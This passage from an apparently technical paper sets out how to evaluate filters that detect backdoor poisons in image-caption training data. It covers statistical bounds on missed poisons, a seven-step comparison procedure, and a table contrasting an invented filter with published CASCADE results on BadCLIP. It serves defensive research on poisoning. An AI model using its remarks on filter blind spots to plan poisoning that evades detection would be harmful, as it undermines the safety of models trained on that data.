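| 2,500 | 0.12% |
| 16,500 | 0.02% |

In 19 tests out of 20, the share of new poisons that score below the lowest of M tested ones is less than about 3/M. A filter that caught all 250 poisons in a test might therefore miss about 200 of 16,500 poisons from the same attack. This limit also applies to the threshold for FPR@100%TPR, even though the researcher sets that threshold after seeing the scores.

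The rule assumes that the new poisons come from the same source as the tested ones. If all 16,500 share one trigger and one set of captions, a perfect result is strong evidence about that trigger and those captions but very little about any others. A defender would usually learn more from testing ten attacks with 1,000 poisons each than from testing one attack with 10,000.

The rule also applies to false positives. If a filter flags none of the 49 clean recordings in the DVS-Gesture pool, its true FPR could still be as high as 6%.

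### A procedure for comparing filters

1. Run every filter on the same poisoned datasets, with the same triggers, captions, poison rates and clean examples. Process clean and poisoned examples in the same way. If the filters need a trained model or a trusted sample, give them the same one where possible. Rerun older filters instead of copying their published rates.

2. Fix each filter's settings and the direction of its score before looking at the poison labels. Save the score of every example, so that other researchers can calculate measures the paper leaves out.

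3. Report the FPR at 90%, 95%, 99% and 100% TPR, with the number of clean examples discarded at each. If a test has fewer than 100 poisons, the last two are the same.

4. When tests have different numbers of poisons, draw equal numbers at random, at least 1,000 times, and report the median and the range of FPR@100%TPR. Keep the result for the full set next to it.

5. Give the result for each attack and show the worst one beside the average. An attacker can choose which attack to use. CASCADE's average FPR@100%TPR is 5.79%, but its rate on BadCLIP is 15.44%. The average also depends on the mix of attacks, and without LC and BadCLIP it would be 3.6%.

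6. Run each filter at the threshold it would use in practice, and report its TPR and FPR there. Then run it on the same data with no poison and report how many examples it removes.

7. Repeat the whole experiment with new random seeds, including the choice of which examples to poison. Subsampling the scores from one run shows how much the lowest poison varies, but not how much the filter does.

The table below lists these items for an invented filter on its hardest attack. The filter's scores follow the normal model with an AUROC of 0.99. The last column gives the published figures for CASCADE on BadCLIP, the attack for which CASCADE's FPR@100%TPR is highest.

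| Item | Invented filter | CASCADE on BadCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 50,000 captioned images from one source | CC3M, number of pairs scored not given |
| Poisons | 250 (0.5%) | 0.5%, number not given |
| Clean examples | 49,750 | Not given |
| AUROC | 0.99 | 0.9358 |
| Clean examples discarded at 90% TPR | 1,070 (2.2%) | Not given |
| Clean examples discarded at 95% TPR | 2,450 (4.9%) | Not given |
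| Clean examples discarded at 99% TPR | 8,010 (16.1%) | Not given |
| Clean examples discarded at 100% TPR | 15,070 (30.3%) | 15.44%, number not given |
| FPR@100%TPR with 25 poisons drawn at random | Median 9%, range 2–30% | Not given |
| Average FPR@100%TPR over all attacks | 12% over six attacks | 5.79% over nine attacks |
| Highest miss rate at the full-recall threshold, 95% confidence | 1.2% | 0.02% with 16,500 poisons, 0.12% with 2,500 |
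| Result at the filter's own threshold | 223 of 250 poisons and 995 of 49,750 clean examples flagged | Not given |
| Removed when the data contain no poison | 1,010 of 50,000 (2.0%) | Not given |
| Variation over repeated runs | FPR@100%TPR of 17–55% in ten runs | Not given |
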